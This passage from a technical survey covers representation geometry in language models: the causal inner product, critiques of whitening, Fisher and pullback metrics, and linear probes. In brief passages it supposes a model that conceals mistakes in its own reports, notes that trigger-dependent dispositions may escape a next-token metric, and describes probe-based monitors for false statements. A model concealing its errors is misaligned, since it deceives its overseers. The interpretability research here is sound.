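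They then computed the inner product Σ_γ⁻¹ between each pair of the 27 directions and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were near zero. The larger values were mostly between related concepts. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. The concept lower⇒upper, which capitalizes a word, overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns.

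Another experiment used the directions as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the activations of random French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones, and the male⇒female direction did not. This supports the idea that concepts are represented linearly, but it is not evidence for any choice of M, because the readout hᵀr_W uses no inner product.

The intervention experiment does depend on M. The researchers wrote or generated 15 contexts that the model would most likely continue with "king", and added Σ_γ⁻¹r_W to the final activation at varying strengths. The male⇒female displacement raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word at a strength of 0.2, and "king" had dropped out of the top five by 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" was the most likely next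 word at high strength, and "queen" reached only second place.

Adding αv to h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αvᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king), which does not depend on h. The shift is therefore the same in any context, and only the ranking of words varies. With v = Σ_γ⁻¹r_W, the shift is α times the causal inner product between the concept's direction and one word pair's difference vector. No layer of the model processes the altered activation before the logits, so the experiment is closer to repeating the heatmap's measurement than to testing it independently.

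### Comparison with the Euclidean product

In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeat the heatmap with the Euclidean inner product. For LLaMA-2-7B, it does nearly as well at the main task, since most separable concepts are close to orthogonal under it too. Either product would usually give the same answer about whether two of these concepts are unrelated.

The two products give different results for a few concepts. The direction from common to rare words has a large Euclidean inner product with many concepts that should be separable from it, but the causal values are much smaller. English⇒French and French⇒German show the opposite pattern. They share a language, and if the three languages were equally far apart, the two differences would have a cosine of −0.5. Their overlap is low under the Euclidean product but high under the causal one, so whitening revealed a relation that was not apparent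 before.

The difference is clearer in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, where the causal heatmap still reflects the meanings of the concepts but the Euclidean one doesn't. Park and colleagues suggest that initialization or some implicit effect of training gave LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors roughly equal variance in all directions, which would make the two inner products similar. They also point out that Gemma uses the same matrix for its starting vectors and its unembedding vectors, but they tested neither explanation.

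*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why the Euclidean product partly succeeds. In its simplified model of language, a concept's readout and displacement often align and have a large inner product. Products between different concepts are often small, so the readouts of different concepts are nearly orthogonal. The alignment resembles the matching of readouts and displacements in regularized linear networks. The theory does not explain the results for Gemma.

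There is some independent evidence against the Euclidean product on unembedding vectors. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a feature dictionary on an unembedding matrix and found no coherent features when it skipped whitening.

### Animals, mammals and orthogonality

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite, so counterfactual word pairs cannot define them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such concepts, working in the whitened space where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product.

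Their argument starts from what a good "animal" vector should do. Adding it should make animal words more likely without favoring "dog" over "cat". That requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector, and a suitable choice of origin makes the dot product zero for every other word. Each concept then has a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Writing ℓ for these vectors, they prove that

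ℓ_animal is orthogonal to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, and also to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal refinement. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a solid shape called a polytope.

They tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction on which the category's words score high and close together. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, noun-category words held out from the estimation scored near 1 and random words scored near 0. The cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent was close to 0 after whitening, but not when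 they only subtracted the mean and kept the Euclidean product.

### The case that whitening does the work

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data would give much the same results. They ran the method on emotion words, on nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and on unembedding vectors from an untrained model. All three appeared to show the orthogonality or the polytopes that the theory predicts for meaningful hierarchies. Even joy and sadness looked orthogonal, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

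The argument is easiest to follow for a hypothetical model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. If the token vectors are linearly independent, whitening can make them all exactly orthogonal and equally long. (Subtracting the mean first leaves a cosine of −1/(k−1) between any two of k tokens, which is negligible for a large vocabulary.) Any invented hierarchy then passes the test. For example, a parent category might contain six tokens and a child category three of those six, with each category represented by the average of its token vectors. If the token vectors have length 1, the inner product of child and parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6, and the inner product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. The parent is therefore orthogonal to the difference between child and parent, whatever the six tokens mean.

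Real models have far more tokens than dimensions. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But random directions in n dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B.

Whitening pushes any unembedding matrix toward this baseline. If the k whitened vectors have equal length, the mean squared cosine between different tokens is (k − n)/(n(k − 1)). That is about 1/n when k is much larger than n, and it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A heatmap full of values near zero is therefore poor evidence that an inner product reflects meaning.

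The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane, so four categories will form a tetrahedron whatever words they contain.

However, the formula fixes only the average. A few pairs can have large cosines as long as the rest are small, and whitening alone doesn't determine which ones. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the overlap between English⇒French and French⇒German.

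### The reply and the shuffling controls

In a reply, Park noted that the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the critics' word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the random baseline. The hierarchy account predicts a positive cosine even for opposites, because both vectors should contain a shared "emotion" component. A positive cosine also doesn't prevent steering from joy to sadness, which would use the difference between the two vectors. That difference had a cosine of 0.68 with the sadness vector.

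Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the ICLR 2025 version of the hierarchy paper adds more. One replaces each category's parent with a random category. Another shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, so the vectors no longer match the words' meanings but every word list stays intact. The researchers ran both with the full word lists, and again with a random 70 percent of the words, drawn separately for each category.

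| Cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent | Full word lists | Separate 70 percent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Real vectors, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The random parents show that high dimension alone does not make u − p orthogonal to p, where u is the child vector and p is the parent vector. If u and p are unrelated, orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between u − p and p is −0.71. For the cosine to be zero, u and p must overlap by a specific and fairly large amount.

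The shuffled vectors show that overlapping word lists can produce that overlap. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, so the arithmetic of the six-token example applies even when the vectors are random. The critics were right that the result with full word lists doesn't demonstrate anything about meaning.

The test with separate samples is more informative. Suppose the vectors are simple averages, which Park and colleagues describe as similar to the discriminant estimates. The product of ℓ_parent and ℓ_child is then the average score of the child's words on the parent's readout, and the product of ℓ_parent with itself is the average score of the parent's own words. Orthogonality means these two products are equal, so mammals score as high for "animal" as animals in general do. If every mammal word was also used to compute the animal vector, the scores can match for that reason alone.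 With separate samples, some mammal words were not used to compute it, and they score as high only if they share something with the other animal words. The scores stayed high for the real vectors and fell for the shuffled ones.

Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also have clearly similar vectors in the real data, and the similarity disappears in the shuffled controls.

The hierarchy paper's intervention results deserve more caution. Park and colleagues added the plant⇒animal vector to activations and computed the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. So individual pairs show sizable off-target changes that cancel in the mean.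 The vectors also came from the full word lists, and the shuffling control shows that a mean near zero can arise with those lists even when the words' meanings play no role.

After these corrections, the remaining evidence for the causal inner product is the pairs that overlap, the scores of words outside the sample, and the failure of the Euclidean product on Gemma. Together these are good evidence that whitened unembedding vectors reflect meaning, and that for Gemma they do so better than the raw vectors. Both papers compare Σ_γ⁻¹ only with the Euclidean product, so these results are not evidence for the particular choice of D or against a milder rescaling.

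### Word statistics as an explanation

A geometry that reflects meaning may still have a simpler cause than the theory proposes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much of the hierarchical structure from how often words appear near one another. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's tree co-occur more often than distant ones, and that the normalized rate falls roughly exponentially with distance. Older word embeddings such as word2vec are, to a good approximation, built from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of these rates.

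For a symmetric tree, they prove that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue varies only with depth. The next eigenvectors separate the main branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. They argue that approximate orthogonality follows from pairwise word statistics, so a model needs no special mechanism to keep "animal" independent of "mammal or bird".

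This doesn't change the geometry, but it weakens one reason for calling it causal. Park and colleagues derive orthogonality from the requirement that each concept can vary without changing the others. If co-occurrence produces nearly the same angles, the angles alone don't establish that a model meets this requirement, and an intervention is needed to show that it does.

### Extension to languages

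Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, apply the causal inner product to all 28 pairings of eight European languages and to three non-linguistic concepts. They use Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, three open models from different developers. Most pairings with no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. They concede that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result, and focus instead on the exceptions.

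The deviations follow known relations between languages. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separates French text from Spanish text, though it involves neither language. Some overlap is unavoidable in this design. If each language had a single vector, the 28 differences would span only seven dimensions, so pairings that share a language couldn't all be orthogonal. The resemblance between related languages is better evidence, since the design doesn't force it.

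Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, as do the four Romance ones, but any four vectors in general position would. Their finding that related languages lie closer together within the shape is more informative. Adding the language directions to activations shifted the log-odds of translated word pairs in the expected direction, but the researchers had little success controlling the text the models generated.

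### Single tokens and the final layer

All these methods need words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. Other tokens have several uses. For example, "est" is French for "east" but also the start of "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues can drop words that split, but they cannot remove the noise from tokens with several uses.

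Word pairs can also be ambiguous. King and queen differ in sex, but also in rank within a deck of cards, and one of the 15 contexts in the intervention experiment is about cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces the problem, though the pronoun⇒possessive concept had only four pairs. Suitable word pairs are hard to think of for concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy, which matter more to alignment research.

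The restriction to the final layer is more serious. The derivation relies on the unembedding vectors and the softmax, but a vector in the middle of the network passes through many nonlinear layers before reaching either. Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an important open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both restrictions by studying hierarchies of entities with multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player, across intermediate layers. It uses a different method, based on linear maps between representations, and does not carry the unembedding covariance back through the network.

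## Measuring directions by their effect on the output

The causal inner product applies only at the final layer, and it counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including those the model gives almost no probability. The Fisher metric has neither limitation. It measures a displacement by how much it changes the predicted distribution, so two nearby activations are close under this metric if they lead to similar predictions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) points out that activations close together in Euclidean distance can produce very different token distributions, and activations far apart can produce nearly the same one.

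### From KL divergence to a matrix

The usual measure of how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [P(y)/Q(y)] over tokens drawn from P. It is zero only when the two are equal. To apply it to a language model, write the softmax as

P_h(y) = exp(hᵀγ_y − ψ(h)), where ψ(h) = log Σ_z exp(hᵀγ_z)

Now add a displacement δ to the final activation h. Taking logarithms and averaging over the current prediction gives

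KL(P_h ‖ P_{h+δ}) = ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h) − δᵀγ̄

Here γ̄ is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. It is also the gradient of ψ, so the last term cancels the first-order part of the change in ψ. For small δ, what remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H = Σ_y P_h(y) (γ_y − γ̄)(γ_y − γ̄)ᵀ

The matrix H, the Fisher metric at the final layer, is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. Therefore δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes δᵀγ_y under the current prediction. A displacement that raises every logit by the same amount has zero variance and zero length, which is correct because it leaves the softmax output unchanged.

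Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi cites, also supports this choice. It shows that the Fisher metric is, up to scale, the only metric on probability distributions that is unaffected by splitting outcomes in an uninformative way. For example, if a tokenizer replaced "king" with two variants that the model always chose between by a coin toss, the Fisher distances would stay the same. The theorem settles how to measure a change in a distribution, but not whether the next-token distribution is the right one to analyze.

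### A three-token example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "king", (−1, 0) for "queen" and (0, 2) for "table". At h = (0, −1.6), the logits are 0, 0 and −3.2, and the probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Changing the first coordinate of h shifts probability between "king" and "queen", and changing the second raises or lowers the probability of "table". Under these probabilities, the first coordinate of the unembedding vectors has variance 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 and the second has variance 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.08, so H = diag(0.98, 0.08).

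| | Identity | H at the current prediction | H at a uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of (1, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Squared length of (0, 1) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.85 | −0.14 |

A step along the first axis changes the prediction far more than a step of the same length along the second, because "table" is so improbable that a small change in its logit barely changes the probabilities. The estimated KL divergence from adding (0.5, 0) is 0.123, and the exact value is 0.118.

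### The causal inner product as a special case

If every token has the same probability, H is the ordinary covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, Σ_γ, which is the matrix the causal inner product uses for activations. This older inner product is therefore the Fisher metric evaluated at a uniform prediction, whatever the model actually predicts.

The two rules also have different aims. The causal inner product is meant to keep the log-odds of unrelated word pairs fixed. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object that fixed log-odds do not imply fixed probabilities. Adding (0, 3) in the example leaves the log-odds of "king" over "queen" at zero but raises the probability of "table" to 0.89, so "king" and "queen" each fall from 0.49 to 0.05.

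The causal inner product has the practical advantage of using one matrix for every context. Its derivation also gives a reason to expect independent concepts to be orthogonal. The definition of H gives no such reason, and under H the angle between two concepts can change from one prompt to the next.

### Pulling the metric back to an earlier layer

Let x be an activation at an earlier layer, and let h(x) be the final activation that the remaining layers compute from it. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x, known as the Jacobian. A small displacement δ at the earlier layer changes the final activation by about Jδ. Substituting this into the formula for KL gives

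KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is called the pullback Fisher metric. Suppose that in the example the later layers shrink the first coordinate to a tenth of its size and leave the second unchanged, so J = diag(0.1, 1). Then G = diag(0.0098, 0.08), and the output is now more sensitive to changes along the second axis. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that G can be calculated one layer at a time. If K is the Jacobian of a single layer and G is the metric just above it, the metric just below is KᵀGK. The paper also identifies G with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix of the prediction loss, an approximation to the loss's curvature that some optimizers use.

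If a reparameterization replaces x by Ax and the later weights compensate, the derivative of the final activation with respect to the new coordinates is JA⁻¹. The recomputed metric is therefore A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, and the lengths and angles it measures stay the same. In the example, doubling the first coordinate turns the displacement (1, 0) into (2, 0) and divides the first entry of G by four, so the predicted change in the output stays the same. The Euclidean length of the displacement doubles, because the Euclidean inner product uses the identity matrix in both coordinate systems.

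This is not unique to G. The inverse covariance transforms in the same way, and Euclidean angles are also stable in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. The better reason to use G is that its lengths measure something observable, the change in the prediction.

### How accurate the local prediction is

Picozzi made small changes to activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network, and compared the measured KL divergence with the predicted one. The test covered 99 settings in 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The prediction used no fitted constant, and the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

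Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ran a similar test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added 64 random unit vectors to activations at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and found that the prediction closely tracked the result at 60 percent depth. Random vectors are a mild test, because most of a random displacement lies in directions the model is insensitive to.

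### A few sensitive directions

Each eigenvalue of G measures how sensitive the prediction is along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If G were a multiple of the identity, the eigenvalues would all be equal. Wang and colleagues computed the eigenvalues exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations, in 100 contexts per layer. They summarized each spectrum by its effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. If the prediction were equally sensitive along k of the directions and insensitive along the rest, the effective rank would be k.

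| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Median effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Deviation from the nearest multiple of the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

The last column gives the size of what remains after subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the identity from G, relative to the size of G. Large values are less dramatic than they sound, since a metric that was equally sensitive in a tenth of all directions and insensitive in the rest would already deviate by 95 percent. The column mostly reflects how concentrated the sensitivity is, which the effective ranks already show in a form that is easier to interpret.

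Shafran and Geva found even stronger concentration in their larger models. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for eigenvalues λ, which also equals k if k directions share the sensitivity equally. The median ranged from 23 directions in Qwen-2.5-7B to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the dimensions. As in GPT-2 Small, the ratio was lowest in early layers.

Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of only 3 to 6 out of 4,096 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. These figures are probably too low for ordinary text. They come from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, and from contexts in which the three most likely tokens were all forms of chosen verbs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. When three tokens dominate the prediction, H has little variance outside the plane that contains their unembedding vectors.

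The concentration thus begins at the output. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of H fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the tenth is about a tenth of the first. Picozzi also predicted them without computing H, by standardizing the unembedding vectors, multiplying each token's probability by its vector's squared distance from the average, and sorting the results. For nine models from five families not used to design the method, the 8th to 32nd values in this list were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the corresponding eigenvalues.

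Tools that look for concepts can miss the directions that most affect the output. Shafran and Geva compared vectors of equal Euclidean length by the standard deviation of the logit changes they cause, summed over the current and several later positions. Differences of class means scored 90 percent higher than random vectors, and the weights of linear probes scored 38 percent higher. A participation ratio of about 1 percent implies that the most sensitive direction at a single position scores at least nine times as high as a typical random one. Most of the length of a typical concept vector therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the output.

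### Large steps

G describes only infinitesimal steps from one activation, and in the three-token example it badly underestimates the effect of a large step. For the step (0, 3), the metric at the current prediction gives a KL of 0.35. The exact value is 2.08, about six times as much, because "table" stops being improbable as the step proceeds. The causal inner product, which weights tokens uniformly, gives 4.0. This is about twice the exact value, but it does show that the effect is large, so ignoring the current prediction can help when an intervention will change that prediction.

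Trained networks may have more abrupt versions of the same problem. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when an activation just after the first layer was moved gradually toward another, the output barely changed within a region and then changed sharply at its boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and model size. Inside such a region, G can be close to zero in a direction even though moving a little further in that direction completely changes the prediction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that these plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the place where its effect is measured. Local measurements may therefore be least reliable in early layers, where G also differs most from the identity.

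As steps get larger, the direction computed from G can stay accurate for longer than the numerical predictions do. In a small synthetic softmax model, Wang and colleagues took steps with a median size 82 to 1,183 times the radius within which they could guarantee the quadratic formula. The direction computed from G still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact best direction. But that radius is a worst-case bound, and the synthetic model did not have a transformer's layers. In real models, Picozzi used G to predict how much less steering with G would disturb the output than Euclidean steering. The measured advantage was 92 percent of the prediction for the smallest interventions and 76 percent for interventions ten times as large. A common remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the metric after each one.

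### Directions with no effect, and damping

G is often not strictly an inner product, because it gives some nonzero displacements a length of zero. For example, because of the final normalization, doubling the last residual activation leaves the prediction essentially unchanged, so a step along that activation has zero length under G. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) interprets such directions as differences that have no local effect on the prediction. Many other directions have only a tiny effect, and in GPT-2 Small, G's largest eigenvalue is tens of millions of times its smallest.

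This matters when G must be inverted, as when converting a readout into a displacement. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts only "father" and "uncle". The covariance of those two vectors has no information about the difference between "father" and "mother", so no displacement solves the equation for male⇒female. They fix this with damping, which adds to G the same small multiple of the identity, αI, that makes a singular covariance invertible.

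Damping can change the result considerably. In the three-token example without damping, H⁻¹ turns the readout (1, 1) into the displacement (1.02, 12.8), almost all of it along the "table" axis, where changes appear to have little effect on the output. With α = 0.1 the result is (0.93, 5.6), and with α = 1 it is (0.51, 0.93), which is fairly close in direction to the Euclidean answer (1, 1).

Damping replaces G with G + αR, where R is a second metric that the user chooses. Picozzi tested how much this choice matters by reparameterizing the final activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The computed direction stayed the same up to rounding error when R was transformed along with G, but changed by a median of 123 percent of its length when R was reset to the identity in the new coordinates. Damping with the identity therefore brings back the dependence on coordinates that the pullback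 had removed.

This problem is less serious in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Rotations and reflections leave the identity unchanged, and Wang and colleagues account for rescaling by setting α in proportion to the median positive eigenvalue of G. The result is therefore consistent across equivalent versions of the model, although the choice of the identity over, say, the inverse covariance is still a convention.

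Picozzi typically sets the damping constant α to 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue. At the final layer, where eigenvalues fall roughly as one over their rank, only about the first hundred exceed this threshold. In the remaining directions, which make up most of the space, the damped metric is close to Euclidean.

### Cost and variation between contexts

A covariance matrix needs to be computed only once per layer, while G is different for every prompt and position. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions themselves vary between contexts. One can average G over a set of prompts, but the average depends on which prompts are included.

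Computing J in full takes thousands of passes through the later layers for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing only products Gv, each of which takes two partial forward passes and one backward pass. They keep the 1,000 most likely tokens, estimate the 50 leading directions and hold J fixed as the activation moves. The estimate still takes 140 products for each case, and their evaluation of 900 cases on Qwen3-8B used about 31 GPU-hours. This amount of computation is practical for research but large for monitoring every token that a deployed model produces.

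### Effects on later tokens

An activation can affect more than the next token, because attention lets later positions read from it. Suppose a model tends to conceal mistakes when it reports on its own work. Its report may begin with the same words whether or not it goes on to conceal a mistake. A direction that carries this tendency would then have almost no length under a metric based on the next token, even though it determines whether the report conceals the mistake.

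Shafran and Geva extend the calculation by summing the effects on several positions. If J_t is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits at a later position t, and F_t is the Fisher matrix for those logits, the metric is the sum of J_tᵀF_tJ_t over t. They used a horizon of nine positions because the effects of most of their 50 concepts leveled off beyond it. Their concepts included expressions of trust and geographic locations, which can appear within a few words. A disposition that an agent acts on only after hundreds of steps needs a much longer horizon, and one that depends on a trigger absent from the text might not show up at any horizon.

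The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading intermediate activations, also covers effects beyond the next token. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), it averages the derivative of final activations over many prompts and over current and future positions, then applies the unembedding to show what a model could later put into words. Averaging derivatives is not equivalent to averaging G. If a direction makes a word more likely in one context and less likely in another, the two effects can cancel in the averaged derivative, but both add to the direction's length under an averaged G.

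### Frequency and effect

The covariance Σ measures how much activations vary along a direction. This can differ greatly from how much a change along that direction would alter the prediction. In a bilingual corpus, the direction that separates French from English may have a large variance but little effect where the next token is a closing bracket in either language. A direction that activates some behavior in one prompt in a million has almost no variance, but adding it could change the output completely.

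Picozzi shows that the Fisher metric has a counterpart among covariances of activations. A model's predictions and the distribution of its final activations together define a joint distribution over activations and next tokens. The Fisher metric H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when the activation is fixed. Its counterpart is the covariance of the activations when the next token is fixed. The usual whitening matrix is neither of these, because it pools activations over all next tokens. A direction can dominate it simply because the sample contains many kinds of text.

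## Linear probes and concept erasure

A linear probe only has to tell two classes of activations apart, and variation within each class makes this hard. The variance of activations therefore matters even along directions with little effect on the model's output. Concept erasure instead changes the activations so that no linear probe can tell the classes apart. Both tasks start from the difference between the two class means, and the choice of inner product determines how they use it.

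### Fitting and applying a probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect false statements. They run the model on labelled true and false statements and record one activation for each, often at the last token. Logistic regression then looks for a readout w and a constant b that make

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

high for the false statements and low for the true ones. It minimizes the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Once fitted, the probe computes wᵀh + b for each new activation, and a monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

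Like any readout, a fitted probe requires no inner product. The loss doesn't require one either, because it depends on the probe's weights w only through the scores. Unregularized logistic regression therefore makes the same predictions in any coordinates.

This argument assumes that a best readout exists. When there are more dimensions than examples, some readout almost always separates the training classes perfectly, and scaling it up always lowers the loss further, so no readout is best. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites the result that gradient descent then approaches the separator with the widest margin, measured in Euclidean distance. So with a thousand examples and 4,096 dimensions, even logistic regression without a penalty depends on the choice of coordinates.

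### Penalties and early stopping

Most probes discourage large weights with an L2 penalty, a multiple of the readout's squared Euclidean length wᵀw. Yao and colleagues note that, with this penalty, only isometries remain harmless changes of coordinates. For a general inner product G on activations, the matching penalty on readouts is wᵀG⁻¹w. Whitening the activations before applying an L2 penalty is equivalent to penalizing wᵀΣw in the original coordinates, where Σ is the covariance of the activations.

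The two penalties favor different probes. The Euclidean penalty is large when a probe relies on a direction along which activations barely vary, because the weight there must be large to affect the score. The whitened penalty depends only on the variance of the score, so it is no larger for a nearly constant direction than for any other that contributes the same variance.

Early stopping has an effect similar to that of a penalty. If the classes are balanced and w starts at zero, every predicted probability is ½, so the first step of gradient descent is proportional to the difference of the class means. Later steps turn w toward the logistic regression solution. A very strong L2 penalty also keeps w close to the direction of the difference of means.

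This affects how to interpret comparisons between probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) treats a difference-of-means probe as unregularized and uses it to isolate the effect of an L2 penalty, but the probe's direction is the one an extremely strong penalty would produce. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes logistic regression as geometry-agnostic. This is correct without a penalty, but the paper uses the scikit-learn library, which applies an L2 penalty by default.

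### Difference of means and discriminant analysis

Write Δμ for the difference between the two class means and Σ_W for the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary around the mean of their own class. Using Δμ as a probe means converting it from a displacement into the readout GΔμ, so the result depends on G:

- G = identity gives the difference-of-means probe, w = Δμ.
- G = Σ_W⁻¹ gives linear discriminant analysis (LDA), w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

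With a threshold halfway between the means, the difference-of-means probe assigns an activation to the class whose mean is nearer in Euclidean distance, while LDA uses Mahalanobis distance. LDA's readout has the largest gap between the classes' mean scores, relative to the spread of scores within a class, of any readout. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) adds that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. LDA also gives the same predictions after any invertible change of coordinates, because the within-class covariance Σ_W changes along with the mean difference Δμ.

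The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *The Geometry of Truth*, comes in both forms. The basic version scores an activation by its dot product with Δμ. The corrected version uses Σ_W⁻¹Δμ instead, which makes it LDA. They used the corrected version only when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, and the basic version otherwise.

An appendix includes a theorem that, for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. The theorem restricts the weight vector w to unit Euclidean length. With this restriction, it is not true in general, because fixing the length can change the best direction. The result is standard without the restriction.

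### A probe that uses an uninformative coordinate

Let the difference of means be Δμ = (1, 0), so the classes have equal means on the second coordinate, and let Σ_W have rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The LDA readout is then

Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9)/0.19

The probe's direction is (1, −0.9), which has a Euclidean cosine of 0.74 with Δμ, the difference between the class means. The second coordinate cannot distinguish the classes by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the means at 1. For Gaussian classes, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

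The improvement depends on the noise staying the same. In the table, both probes are fixed and only the correlation between the coordinates in the test data changes.

| Correlation in the test data | AUROC of (1, 0) | AUROC of (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| −0.9 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The LDA probe does better only if the correlation stays above 0.45. This supports Marks and Tegmark's decision to drop the correction on new datasets. However, a shift in the data can also harm a difference-of-means probe, for example by moving the class means.

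### Filters and patterns

The weight of −0.9 is easy to misread as evidence that the second coordinate carries the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned of this mistake in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal size. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

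They call the weights a filter, because they extract a signal and suppress everything else. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. To convert the filter w of a single signal into a pattern, they compute

a ∝ Σw

which is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. This is the conversion from a readout to a displacement with G = Σ⁻¹. In the example, Σ_W(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), so the pattern correctly points along the first coordinate. The overall covariance gives the same direction, because it differs from Σ_W only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ. For LDA, the pattern is always the difference of means.

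A probe can also give zero weight to a coordinate that carries the concept. If Δμ were (1, 0.9) with the same Σ_W, the LDA readout would be proportional to (1, 0). The class means would differ by 0.9 in the second coordinate, but that coordinate would add nothing to what the first provides.

The size of a probe's weights is therefore poor evidence of whether a concept lies in particular neurons or dimensions. A pattern is better evidence, but it only reflects what varies with the score. If the false statements in a sample are longer than the true ones, the pattern will include length. The pattern also doesn't establish that the model uses the concept.

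### Estimating and shrinking the covariance

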